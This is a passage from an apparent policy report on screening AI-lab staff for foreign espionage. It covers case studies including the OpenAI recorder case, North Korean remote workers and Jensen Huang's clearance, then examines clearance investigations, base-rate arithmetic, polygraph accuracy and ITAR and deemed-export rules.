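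By November the FBI knew about the trip and had alerted GE. Agents confronted the engineer, who agreed to help them, and from then on the FBI shaped what Xu received. In January 2018 Xu asked for details of GE's specifications and design process. The engineer sent two GE-approved pages with a warning that the contents were proprietary. Xu then wanted a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop, and later a meeting in Europe where he could copy them. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived for the meeting on April 1, 2018.

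Belgium sent Xu to the United States that October, making him the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited there for trial. A jury convicted him of attempted economic espionage and related crimes in November 2021, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The United States released him in a prisoner exchange with China in November 2024.

A search of the engineer's records would have correctly found nothing to disqualify him. GE instead needed to know that a stranger had offered him money to talk about engines, and he had reason not to report the offer because he had broken company rules by going.

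The case also shows why the FBI might keep a suspect's name out of the databases that screening officials search. Investigators knew in late 2017 that Xu, a Chinese officer, was cultivating this man. If an agency had then withdrawn a credential from him, Xu would probably have dropped the contact and looked for someone else at GE.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The most recent case is unresolved. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one crime, illegally intercepting oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty. They have not charged him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia.

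Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi, studied computer science at MIT and earned a master's degree in data science at the University of California, Berkeley. He interned at Microsoft and SAP, worked at Meta for five years and was a founding engineer at a delivery start-up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). He became an American permanent resident in 2020. He is listed as a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh, where a Saudi prince became a partner around the same time. OpenAI hired him in July 2025, and he worked on its product team.

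According to Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, prosecutors' allegations begin about a year later, in mid-August 2026, when the engineer asked an internal OpenAI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. In late September, someone used a chatbot account in his wife's name to ask for help building an audio recorder with encrypted storage and remote listening. The FBI tied that account to him through shared identifiers and internet addresses. The complaint does not charge his wife.

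On September 30 OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. A model like it sold for $24 on Amazon. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

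The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere showed him near it on ten days that month. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him looking behind the television on October 5. That day security staff found a second recorder in a bag that held his wallet and identification. OpenAI said it had used its own models to trace the device to him. It fired him, and agents arrested him on October 9.

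The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The FBI agent who wrote the affidavit could not say whether the recorder had captured anything, because nobody could recover the files on its memory card. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) noted that the complaint also does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

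Prosecutors have since described much more material. In a November filing, they said they had found hundreds of audio files, with AI-generated transcripts, on his personal computer. Dozens of the files were of OpenAI meetings or conversations in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Prosecutors also found photographs of a confidential partnership document on his phone. The recordings ran to more than 160 hours and included at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting.

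The dispute in the case is over what his Saudi contacts mean. In arguing against bail, prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also alleged that he was in touch with officials of the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, in August and September. According to Antena 3, he repeatedly asked OpenAI's Codex tool about the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

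His family's travel is also in dispute. Prosecutors said the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for his wife and infant son, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. After that flight was canceled, a member of the Saudi military booked them another flight. His lawyer replied that the service member is related to his wife by marriage, that she left because of a visa problem and that she plans to return.

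His lawyers deny that he has "special or covert ties" to the Saudi government and describe him as an overcurious tinkerer with no worse motive. An earlier lawyer, William Pernik, urged people not to draw conclusions from his nationality and said that the family had booked the flights before any of this happened.

Some of the contacts were public. Alfozan had said on an Arabic podcast that he hoped to return to Saudi Arabia one day, and that a group of Saudi professionals in the Bay Area had discussed advising companies at home. He hosted a round table that the communications minister attended. A well-known expatriate engineer would have such contacts even if he were doing nothing wrong, but a state that wanted information from OpenAI would find him easy to approach.

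A federal judge, Alex Tse, ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk on October 19 and reversed himself on November 24. By then prosecutors had conceded that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the hearing, a prosecutor said that Alfozan's computer held trade-secret material and that investigators had counted 540 recordings on one device, while Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

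He set bond at $1 million, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reported Alfozan's release the next day. His trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, though the defense plans to ask for more time.

The argument about his motive hardly affects whether the checks would have flagged him. Nobody has reported a conviction, a watchlist entry or a problem with his immigration status. The port rules accept permanent residents, and a nuclear operator who called his former employers would have confirmed an impressive career. His Riyadh investment role was public, and a question about outside business interests should have brought it up, but the existing programs do not treat such a role as a problem. The events in the complaint began more than a year after he was hired. OpenAI found the recorder in a routine check of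 the room, and its logs and cameras then led to him.

### North Korean workers under false names

North Korea's government sends thousands of programmers abroad, mostly to China and Russia, to take remote jobs at foreign companies and send most of their pay home. They use false or stolen identities, which a check at hiring could detect, and a company that discovered who they were would not hire them.

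The scheme needs helpers in the United States. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, received employers' laptops at her home, kept them running and let workers overseas control them, so that the workers appeared to be in the country. Prosecutors said the workers she helped used the identities of 68 Americans to get jobs at more than 300 companies and brought in about $17 million. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Most of these workers seem to want wages, but some also take data. In a case that prosecutors announced in June 2025, a worker had gained access to export-controlled files at a California defense contractor that develops AI equipment.

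In July 2024, KnowBe4, a Florida company that trains people to recognize online scams, described how it had hired a North Korean IT worker. It interviewed the applicant by video four times, confirmed that the face matched the photograph on the application, checked references and ran a background check. The checks found no problems because the applicant was using the identity of a real American with a clean record, and the photograph was a stock image altered with AI. The new employee began loading malicious software as soon as the company's laptop arrived. KnowBe4's monitoring software detected this, and the company cut off the laptop's access.

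Searching by name therefore made matters worse, because it gave KnowBe4 confidence based on an honest stranger's record. The government's check of a worker's legal status can fail in the same way if it only confirms that a name matches a Social Security number. Prosecutors in the Chapman case said false information reached the Department of Homeland Security more than 100 times.

Fingerprints alone would not catch a programmer who has never been to the United States, because none would be on file. Fingerprinting helps because the applicant has to appear in person. An applicant for a port credential brings identity documents to an enrollment center and is photographed and fingerprinted there. A programmer in northeastern China cannot do that, and a helper who goes instead puts their own photograph and fingerprints on record.

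Some helpers would still take the risk. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a Maryland man who pleaded guilty in 2025, used his own name and American passport to get remote jobs at 13 companies and let a man in China do the work. One of the jobs was on software for the Federal Aviation Administration. Vong would have passed an identity check because he was who he claimed to be. A lab could close this gap by checking, more than once, that the person doing the work is the person it hired. Most AI researchers work in an office where colleagues know them, which makes the trick harder, so labs are most exposed through remote contractors.

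### The cases against the checks

The table shows whether the main checks would have flagged the people in these cases. The entries are estimates from public records, except for KnowBe4, which published the results of its own screening. For credit and psychological tests, there are no warning signs in the public accounts of these cases, but there is too little information to say more.

| Person | Criminal record and watchlist | Identity and legal status | Employment, education and references | Credit and psychological tests | What brought the case to light |
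|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Nothing until his 2024 indictment | In order | Real career | No known warning | Uploads from China, then an investor event in Beijing |
| Abouammo, Twitter | Nothing until his 2019 arrest | American citizen | Real career | Payments went to Lebanon | FBI investigation |
| Alzabarah, Twitter | Nothing until 2019 charges | No known problem | Real career | No known warning | Warning from intelligence officials |
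| GE Aviation engineer (never charged) | Nothing | No known problem | Real career | No known warning | FBI investigation of the Chinese approach |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (awaiting trial) | Nothing reported before his arrest | Permanent resident | Real career, with a public role at a Riyadh investment firm | No known warning | Room check, logs and cameras |
| North Korean IT workers | Clean, because the record was someone else's | Name check passes; appearing in person would usually expose them | False or borrowed history, which references may support | Someone else's credit history | Monitoring software, law enforcement |

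Timing explains much of the pattern. Ding had worked at Google for about three years when he started copying files, and Alzabarah had worked at Twitter for nearly two when he met the Saudi official in Washington. Only the North Korean workers deceived their employers from the first day.

These cases are a biased sample of state recruitment because all of them failed in the end. Ding appeared in public as the head of a rival company, and the FBI trapped Xu through his own target. An employee who took only files they needed for work, kept quiet and stayed in the job might never be caught. Someone a state had placed under their real name might also go undetected. The number of Chinese cases also partly reflects the great effort the FBI has put into investigating Chinese economic espionage.

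The sample is also biased against the checks. It contains only people who got inside, so every check that might have stopped them had failed or had never been tried. Prosecutors in the Chapman case mentioned three attempts by the overseas workers to get jobs at two federal agencies, most of them unsuccessful. The applicants who were stopped would not appear in a table like this one, whatever stopped them.

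## Does the deeper investigation behind a security clearance catch spies?

Ordinary record checks miss the events that mattered most in these cases, such as the gift of a watch in London or a paid lecture in Nanjing, because they do not appear in police files. Investigators for a security clearance ask applicants directly about foreign contacts and also talk to people who know them. Anyone who gets the clearance must keep reporting such contacts. Of the existing American systems, this one should have the best chance of finding a recruited engineer.

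### What a clearance adds

Applicants first fill in a questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's new revelations on affairs expose security blindspot* (2026) describes it as a 130-page form covering drug use, foreign travel, work history and contacts with foreigners. Applicants must list any foreigner with whom they have had continuing contact in the past seven years and to whom they are "bound by affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation". They must also declare foreign property and business interests, and job offers from foreigners. Knowingly giving a false answer is a federal crime.

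Investigators then check the answers. For a secret clearance they rely mostly on records, including a credit report. For top secret they also interview the applicant in person and speak to their colleagues, neighbors and other acquaintances. A friend who mentions the applicant's business partner in Dubai may expose an omission on the form.

Officials judge the results under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD 4, which the director of national intelligence issued in 2017. Three of its thirteen guidelines deal with loyalty to other countries:

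- Allegiance to the United States. This covers espionage, sabotage and terrorism, and support for people who commit them.
- Foreign influence. This covers relatives, friends, business partners or property abroad that could divide a person's loyalty or expose them to pressure. Officials consider whether the country in question is known for spying on Americans.
- Foreign preference. This covers acts that suggest a person favors another country, such as taking a job in a foreign government. Holding a second citizenship is not disqualifying by itself.

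The foreign-influence guideline differs most from the rules for ports and airports, because an applicant can fail it without having done anything wrong. An engineer could be refused because her parents live under a government that threatens the relatives of emigrants. Officials may still approve her if her ties to the United States are deep enough, but they must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

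After the clearance is granted, a companion directive, SEAD 3, requires holders to get approval for private trips abroad. They must report contact with anyone they know or suspect works for a foreign intelligence service, and any continuing relationship with a foreigner that involves affection, obligation or intimacy. People cleared for top secret must also report foreign bank accounts, property and business involvement.

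These rules would have covered much of what happened at Google and GE Aviation. The GE engineer would have needed permission to go to Nanjing, and Linwei Ding would have had to report his Chinese company if he had been cleared for top secret. Either man could have said nothing, but concealment is easier to prove than espionage. Ding's espionage convictions failed for lack of evidence about his intentions, and showing that he broke a disclosure rule would not have required that evidence.

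### Who gets caught and who gets through

The clearance process has stopped at least one person a foreign state tried to place. Glenn Duffie Shriver, a young American living in Shanghai, answered an advertisement in 2004 for someone to write a paper on relations between the United States and China. The people who paid him turned out to be Chinese intelligence officers, who encouraged him to apply for American government jobs and gave him about $70,000 in all. He failed the Foreign Service exam twice, then applied to the CIA.

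Shriver had a clean record and a real degree. During the CIA's screening in 2010, he lied about his contacts with Chinese intelligence officers on the questionnaire and in interviews. The FBI arrested him that June, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison. The court papers do not show whether the screening exposed him or counterintelligence officers already suspected him. Either way, the questions led him to tell lies that prosecutors could use.

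It is hard to know how many other spies the process has stopped. Officials refuse people clearances over foreign ties without showing that they are spies, and most of those refused presumably aren't. Researchers know much more about the spies who got through.

The best public source is a database at the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the Defense Department set up in 1986 after John Walker's arrest. Walker, a Navy radioman who handled codes, had spied for the Soviet Union for about 20 years. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) uses the database to study 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses. The center's researchers coded the cases from published sources and included attempts and conspiracies as well as completed spying. Most of the 209 passed national security information, usually classified, to a foreign government.

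Herbig groups the spies by when they began. The 67 who started in 1990 or later are the most useful for a modern employer, and 60 percent of them volunteered. The other 40 percent were recruited, 60 percent of them by a foreign intelligence service and the rest by family or friends. By these figures, a foreign service recruited only about 16 of the 67, or roughly a quarter.

A check built to spot recruiters is poorly suited to catching spies who volunteer. The volunteers most often began by contacting a foreign embassy, which an employee can do years after the investigation ends.

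Credit checks also look less useful for this group, since 68 percent received no payment. Money was a motive for 28 percent, down from 45 percent of those who began spying in the 1980s. Divided loyalties were the second most common motive, at 22 percent. Questions about foreign ties should work best on that 22 percent. The questions may be more useful than that share suggests, though, because a 2008 report in the same series found that recent offenders were more likely than their predecessors to have been born abroad and to have foreign relatives or business connections.

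Clearances also cover a smaller share of spies than they once did. Among the offenders Herbig studied, recent ones were more likely than earlier ones to have no clearance, work as contractors or hold jobs unrelated to their spying. Three-quarters of the recent offenders passed information before anyone stopped them.

Investigators may also look for earlier trouble in a person's life. Herbig treats personal crises as possible triggers for espionage, and the case of CIA officer Aldrich Ames fits well. He had heavy debts from a divorce and a history of drinking. In April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered secrets for $50,000. Over the next nine years he received more than $2 million and betrayed at least ten Soviet agents whom Moscow then executed.

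The CIA had plenty of chances to notice Ames's spying. He broke the rules by not reporting a relationship he began in Mexico City with a Colombian diplomat, whom he later married. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a government salary, and a colleague told the agency's counterintelligence staff about his spending. Ames said his wife's family was rich. The CIA reinvestigated him in 1991, and he kept his clearance. He was arrested in February 1994, after investigators matched deposits in his bank accounts to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

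An investigation can collect the right facts and still fail, because someone has to interpret them. Many CIA officers drank or had expensive divorces, and some had married into money, so those facts alone would not identify a spy.

Herbig's sample fits an AI lab imperfectly. It covers Americans, so it would exclude engineers like Ding, Ali Alzabarah and Abdulrahman Alfozan, but labs hire many foreign nationals. Most of the 209 cases involve government secrets, and about two-thirds of the offenders began before 1990. Unlike a Navy radioman, a lab employee with stolen training methods can use them to start a company, as Ding tried to do, without ever approaching an embassy.

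Like the cases at Google and Twitter, the sample also leaves out any spy whom nobody caught.

### When the people you are looking for are rare

Even a good check has trouble finding spies because the base rate, the share of people screened who are spies, is very low.

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, five of whom work for a foreign state. Its screening check finds 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Both rates are invented, and nobody has shown that a real background investigation does so well.

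1. The check flags 80 percent of the five recruits, which is 4 people.
2. It also flags 5 percent of the 4,995 other staff, which is about 250 people.
3. The lab now has about 254 names, and 4 of them, or 1.6 percent, are recruits.

About 63 of every 64 people the check flags are innocent, and it misses one recruit.

The check still provides useful information. Before it, any given employee had a one in 1,000 chance of being a recruit. Afterward, the chance is one in 64 for a person on the list, about 16 times higher, and about one in 4,700 for someone who passed.

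The table shows how the result changes with the number of recruits and the rate of false alarms. The check finds 80 percent of recruits in every row.

| Recruits among 5,000 staff | Rate of false alarms | Recruits flagged | Innocent staff flagged | Share of flagged people who are recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 1% | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| 50 | 5% | 40 | 248 | 14% |

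Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last recruit. If the check caught all five recruits but still flagged 5 percent of everyone else, only 2 percent of the people flagged would be recruits.

A lab could run a second check on the 254. If that check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would narrow the group to about 16 people, three of them recruits. The government's price for its deepest standard investigation was $5,410 in 2023. At that price, checking all 254 would cost about $1.4 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

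The weak point is the assumption that mistakes in the first check and the investigation are unrelated. If the first check flags an innocent engineer because he sends money to his brother in Beijing, an investigator who then looks at his finances and foreign contacts will find the same brother and payments, and will probably flag him again.

The false alarm rate might also be far higher than 5 percent at a lab with many foreign employees. If 40 percent of the innocent staff had close relatives abroad and the lab flagged them all, it would have about 2,000 people to investigate.

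The harm from false positives depends on what happens to the people on the list. If the lab fires all 254, it damages the careers of 250 innocent people to remove four recruits. If it reviews their recent file transfers and talks to the ones with unexplained downloads, most of them may not be harmed. Refusing a clearance is closer to firing, because a person whose job requires one usually can't keep the job without it.

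### Polygraphs

Some intelligence agencies, including the CIA, add a polygraph test to the background investigation. The examiner records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during the interview and looks for stronger reactions to questions about spying or other misconduct. Fear and anger can cause the same reactions as lying.

Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying. His Soviet handlers had given him no special technique, only advice to sleep well and stay relaxed.

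One man's success is not enough to calculate an error rate, but in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of the National Research Council estimated what such tests could achieve. The council is part of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and the Energy Department had asked for the study after fears of espionage at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, which is the same base rate as in the invented lab.

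The committee calculated the results for two ways of setting the test, assuming that it was quite accurate.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive enough to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 2 |
| Strict enough to avoid most false alarms | 2 of 10 | About 40 of 9,990 | 8 |

With the sensitive setting, only one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The strict setting gives the agency a short list of names but misses most of the spies, who then have a passed test on file. For the 5,000-person lab, the sensitive setting would produce about 800 false alarms, compared with 250 from the invented check.

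The committee thought its assumption about accuracy was generous. Most research on polygraphs tests them on a known event, such as a theft, where the examiner can ask about specific details. In screening, the examiner does not know whether anything has happened and has to ask broad questions. The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees.

Defenders of the polygraph argue that it can be useful even if it does not detect lies well. Some people confess to misconduct because they believe the machine works, and others may never apply. The committee accepted that both effects were plausible but warned that overconfidence in the test could lead officials to relax other precautions.

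An AI lab could not copy the lie detector tests on its own, because a 1988 law bars most private employers from using them on job applicants and staff. One exception lets federal agencies test certain contractors' employees. Given the committee's figures, a lab loses little by not using the tests.

### Jensen Huang and the duty to report

Investigators have to rely on clearance holders for most of what they want to know about foreign contacts after hiring. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the chips that many AI companies use to train their models, gave Congress an unusually public account of how this self-reporting can fail.

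On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to him. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that was a major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he acknowledged an affair on November 8 and resigned four days later. Nvidia's board reinstated him by November 23, after President Trump pressed its directors.

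China denies the allegation about her, according to *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Trump has rejected it too, and some lawmakers have said her links to China's Ministry of State Security are not clear-cut, as Drozdiak and Birnbaum reported in *Nvidia CEO Huang to avoid intelligence panel scrutiny in Congress hearing*. Jensen Huang told senators he did not believe she was an asset.

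Jensen Huang held a Q clearance, the Energy Department's equivalent of top secret. The department granted it in 2019 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which uses Nvidia's chips in supercomputers, according to CNN reporting relayed by Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's security clearance that helped him access US's nuclear secrets, revoked* (2026). He told Congress he needed it for visits, not for secret briefings.

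On December 1, leaders of two House committees questioned Jensen Huang under oath behind closed doors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority, reported that he did not recall whether his clearance was active, what level it was or whether he had received training for it. According to the summary, he also did not recall whether he had told the government about his affairs.

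Two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, told him that he had been required to report close and continuing foreign contacts, especially romantic ones, and asked whether he had reported Alice Huang. "I did not," he replied, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance*. He said that "my understanding is that I did not have to disclose Alice in the form", and that his lawyers had advised him so. Other people had filled out the form for him, and he had asked the lawyers about it only after the news broke.

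Several specialists rejected that explanation. David Laufman, a former head of the Justice Department's counterintelligence section, told Bloomberg that Huang had to disclose the relationship while it was continuing. Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang had security clearance until November, US lawmaker says*, said that holders of any level of clearance must report significant close contacts. He said that someone who accidentally omitted a contact would probably only lose the clearance, while a deliberate omission could be a felony.

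Cortez Masto asked about the duty to report, but Huang's reply was about the form. He met Alice Huang in late 2023, according to The Business Times' *'I don't believe a word that you say'*, and their sexual relationship lasted from late 2024 to early 2026. A 2019 questionnaire could not have mentioned her, so his lawyers might be right that the original form was in order. But SEAD 3 is meant to cover relationships that begin after the form is complete.

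Officials told CNN that a Q clearance is generally valid for five years, so he would have been due for a new investigation in 2024. They also said that the government reassessed his status in March 2026, when Trump appointed him to a council of science advisers. A new questionnaire then would have covered the previous seven years, including the whole relationship, but it is unclear from public accounts whether he completed one.

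The simplest explanation for his silence is that he did not know the rules. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had no idea what type of clearance he held and that nobody had given him a defense briefing. Many senators thought he was being evasive. Training would help an executive who had forgotten the rule but not one who was hiding an affair.

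Nvidia knew no more than the government did. He told senators he had not volunteered the affairs to the board, and the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that he had not known about the one with Alice Huang, according to CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says she had unmonitored access at least once to his phone and computer in China, which held sensitive company information. He says he does not believe he gave her any of that information. The reports describe no criminal charges against him.

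American intelligence agencies found the alleged connection by looking at Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the clearance process contributed. In the Twitter case, the warning about Alzabarah also came from intelligence officials.

Officials were slow to settle whether Jensen Huang still had his clearance. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say* (2026) reported in late November that he did. About a week later, the network's sources said that the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had rescinded it in mid-November, after he resigned. Energy Secretary Chris Wright agreed that it had ended with Huang's departure and said he was "quite unlikely" to get a new one, according to Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026).

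Huang is a chief executive whose staff fill in his forms, so he is a poor guide to how millions of other clearance holders behave. Some of them do report new partners and awkward approaches, and the public rarely hears about it. They may also have more to lose, because an engineer at a defense contractor who loses a clearance can lose the job too. Huang lost access to the nuclear laboratories, but he is running Nvidia again and can see its chip designs without a clearance.

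## Can foreign ties be checked without shutting out foreign researchers?

Most people at an AI lab will never fill in a clearance questionnaire, but their employer could still ask some of the same questions. A foreign-influence check covers a person's foreign contacts, obligations, money and travel. None of the port, airport, chemical or nuclear programs requires one. Such a check differs from a nationality check, because a citizen may be on a foreign payroll and someone with a foreign passport may have no ties that a government could exploit.

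### A test written for arms exports

American export law already contains a check of this kind. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control exports of military equipment and the technical data behind it. A Canadian or French company that the State Department allows to receive such data may employ nationals of other countries. Section 126.18 sets out when the company may give those employees access without separate approval from the department.

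According to eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers* (2026), the company can rely on a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise it must have its employees sign a nondisclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries that the United States restricts. These contacts include:

- regular travel to such a country
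- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- continued allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from it
- a home there
- a salary or other continuing payments from it
- any other act that suggests a risk of diversion, which means passing the data to someone who may not have it

The rule does not bar anyone for nationality alone, but the company must presume that an employee with substantive contacts in any of eight countries poses a risk, unless the State Department decides otherwise. FindLaw, a legal reference site, lists the countries as Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Saudi Arabia is not on the list, so the presumption would not have applied to the Saudi contacts in the Twitter and OpenAI cases.

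The substantive-contacts test dates from 2011. Officials had previously looked at an employee's nationality or place of birth, and foreign companies complained that this conflicted with their countries' human rights laws. One commenter wanted to keep the old standard and cited Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia, three engineers convicted in cases involving military technology and China. In the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), officials replied that all three were naturalized American citizens, so the new rule would not have affected their prosecutions. They also said all three would have failed the test, though that is easy to claim in hindsight, after investigators have spent years documenting a suspect's contacts.

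The test also leaves a lot to judgment. DDTC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the State Department office that runs ITAR, describes it as a "discretionary standard" and tells companies to try to settle doubtful cases themselves, so two companies could reach different decisions about the same person.

### Two invented engineers

Section 126.18 applies to the staff of foreign companies, so an American lab would be adopting the test voluntarily. It could start from the 17 sample questions in *Implementation Considerations* (2011), the State Department's guidance on the rule, and replace the references to military data with references to its own secrets.

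Suppose the lab asks the questions of two engineers who work on the same training code. Mei grew up in Hangzhou, came to the United States for a doctorate and has an H-1B work visa. Her parents still live in Hangzhou, where her father taught at a state university until he retired. Daniel grew up in Ohio. A consulting firm in Singapore pays him $3,000 a month to answer questions about AI data centers, and he has never asked who its clients are.

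| Subject of the question | Mei | Daniel | What the lab would want to know next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private travel abroad | Hangzhou every second winter | Singapore twice last year | Who paid, and whom they met |
| Foreign passport | Chinese | None | Nothing more, since a passport alone does not disqualify anyone |
| Business contacts abroad | None | The consulting firm | Who owns the firm and who its clients are |
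| Relatives who work for a foreign government | Father, now retired | None | Whether he still has official duties |
| Payments from abroad | None | $3,000 a month | What he provides in return |
| Requests for protected information | None | None, he says | What the firm has asked him so far |

Under the rule's wording, Mei is the greater concern. Her parents are Chinese nationals and she is in continuing contact with them, so the presumption covers her. Daniel's money comes from Singapore, which is not one of the eight countries.

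Official guidance does not treat every foreign tie as disqualifying. In 2011 the State Department said it did not intend to deny access solely because of family contacts "in a context posing no risk of diversion", and that travel to a restricted country was not an automatic bar. *Implementation Considerations* tells companies to ask whether a foreign business is legitimate, a front or a "paper" company, and whether anyone can confirm this independently. Mei's answers raise few further questions, while Daniel cannot say who is paying for his advice.

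A lab's decision would depend on whether its staff followed the presumption or the guidance. Compliance officers would have reason to follow the presumption if their managers would blame them for a leak but not for losing a good engineer.

The Chinese government could put pressure on Mei through her parents. The lab would learn from the questionnaire that they live in Hangzhou, but not whether an official had visited them. Perhaps the most useful thing the lab could do is tell Mei whom to call if an official did visit. The State Department's sample nondisclosure agreement includes a promise to promptly report any unauthorized request.

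Daniel could also hide the payments. The last sample question is whether the employee has answered all the others honestly, and a spy would say yes. But if the lab found out about the payments some other way, the false answer would give it grounds to dismiss him.

### What a technology control plan adds

American companies face a related rule for civilian technology with military uses. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may require a license for such a "deemed export", along with a technology control plan, a written account of how the company will keep controlled information from people who may not see it. According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, the agency looks for six elements in a plan:

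1. management's commitment to follow export law
2. physical security
3. information security
4. screening of personnel
5. training
6. self-evaluation

Under a *Sample Technology Control Plan* for defense contractors, foreign employees attend a briefing on exactly what information they may receive. The company may give them distinctive badges, escorts or a separate work area. Their supervisors must learn the export rules.

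Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes that AI labs adapt these plans. Labs would check only immigration status and government lists for most staff, and would also look at substantive contacts for jobs with more sensitive access. The article also recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file, and a record of opened files would miss it.

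If Mei's work involved technology that needed a license for China, the lab would have to apply for her by name, because BIS accepts only one person per application. According to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), the application includes her education, jobs, research and any military service, with an explanation for every gap. She could also list family or property in the United States. BIS's policy is to approve the license if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion, but the lab must keep her away from the controlled work while she waits.

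Daniel would need no license, because he is a citizen. Mei would not need one either if she got a green card, although her parents would still be in Hangzhou. If she had become a British citizen before moving to California, BIS would treat her as British. Linwei Ding was already a permanent resident when he began copying Google's files, and Abdulrahman Alfozan was one when OpenAI hired him, so the deemed-export rule would not have applied to either man.

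ITAR is stricter because the State Department's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests keeping these employees out of work designed to draw weapons information from a model, such as some safety tests, while letting them keep their general access to models.

### What nationality costs as a shortcut

Excluding foreigners would let a lab or government avoid all these questions, but it could shut out many leading researchers. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of the leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That group includes naturalized citizens and green-card holders, so a rule based on citizenship or visas would exclude fewer people. The article also cites a count showing that 38 percent of researchers who published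 at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

Excluding foreigners would also be an inaccurate way to find spies. As with flagging everyone who has close relatives abroad, nearly all the people it excluded would be innocent, and it would not exclude Daniel.

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, shows how such shortcuts can mislead investigators. According to Navy Times, about 30 percent of its 77 cases involved academics accused of hiding Chinese partnerships or funding. Often the rules had not required them to disclose the ties, or the ties did not exist. Prosecutors dropped nearly all the charges against scientists. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities blamed proxies such as nationality, affiliation and co-authorship, which led investigators to treat co-authors as direct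 collaborators and old ties as current.

A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied to Pentagon investigators about his part in a Chinese talent program. He is an American, so a nationality filter would have missed him. Another jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, but judges later threw out every count. In two of the initiative's stronger cases, prosecutors had evidence of what the defendants had done. Xu Yanjun was the intelligence officer who pursued the GE Aviation engineer, and Xiaorong You stole coating formulas.

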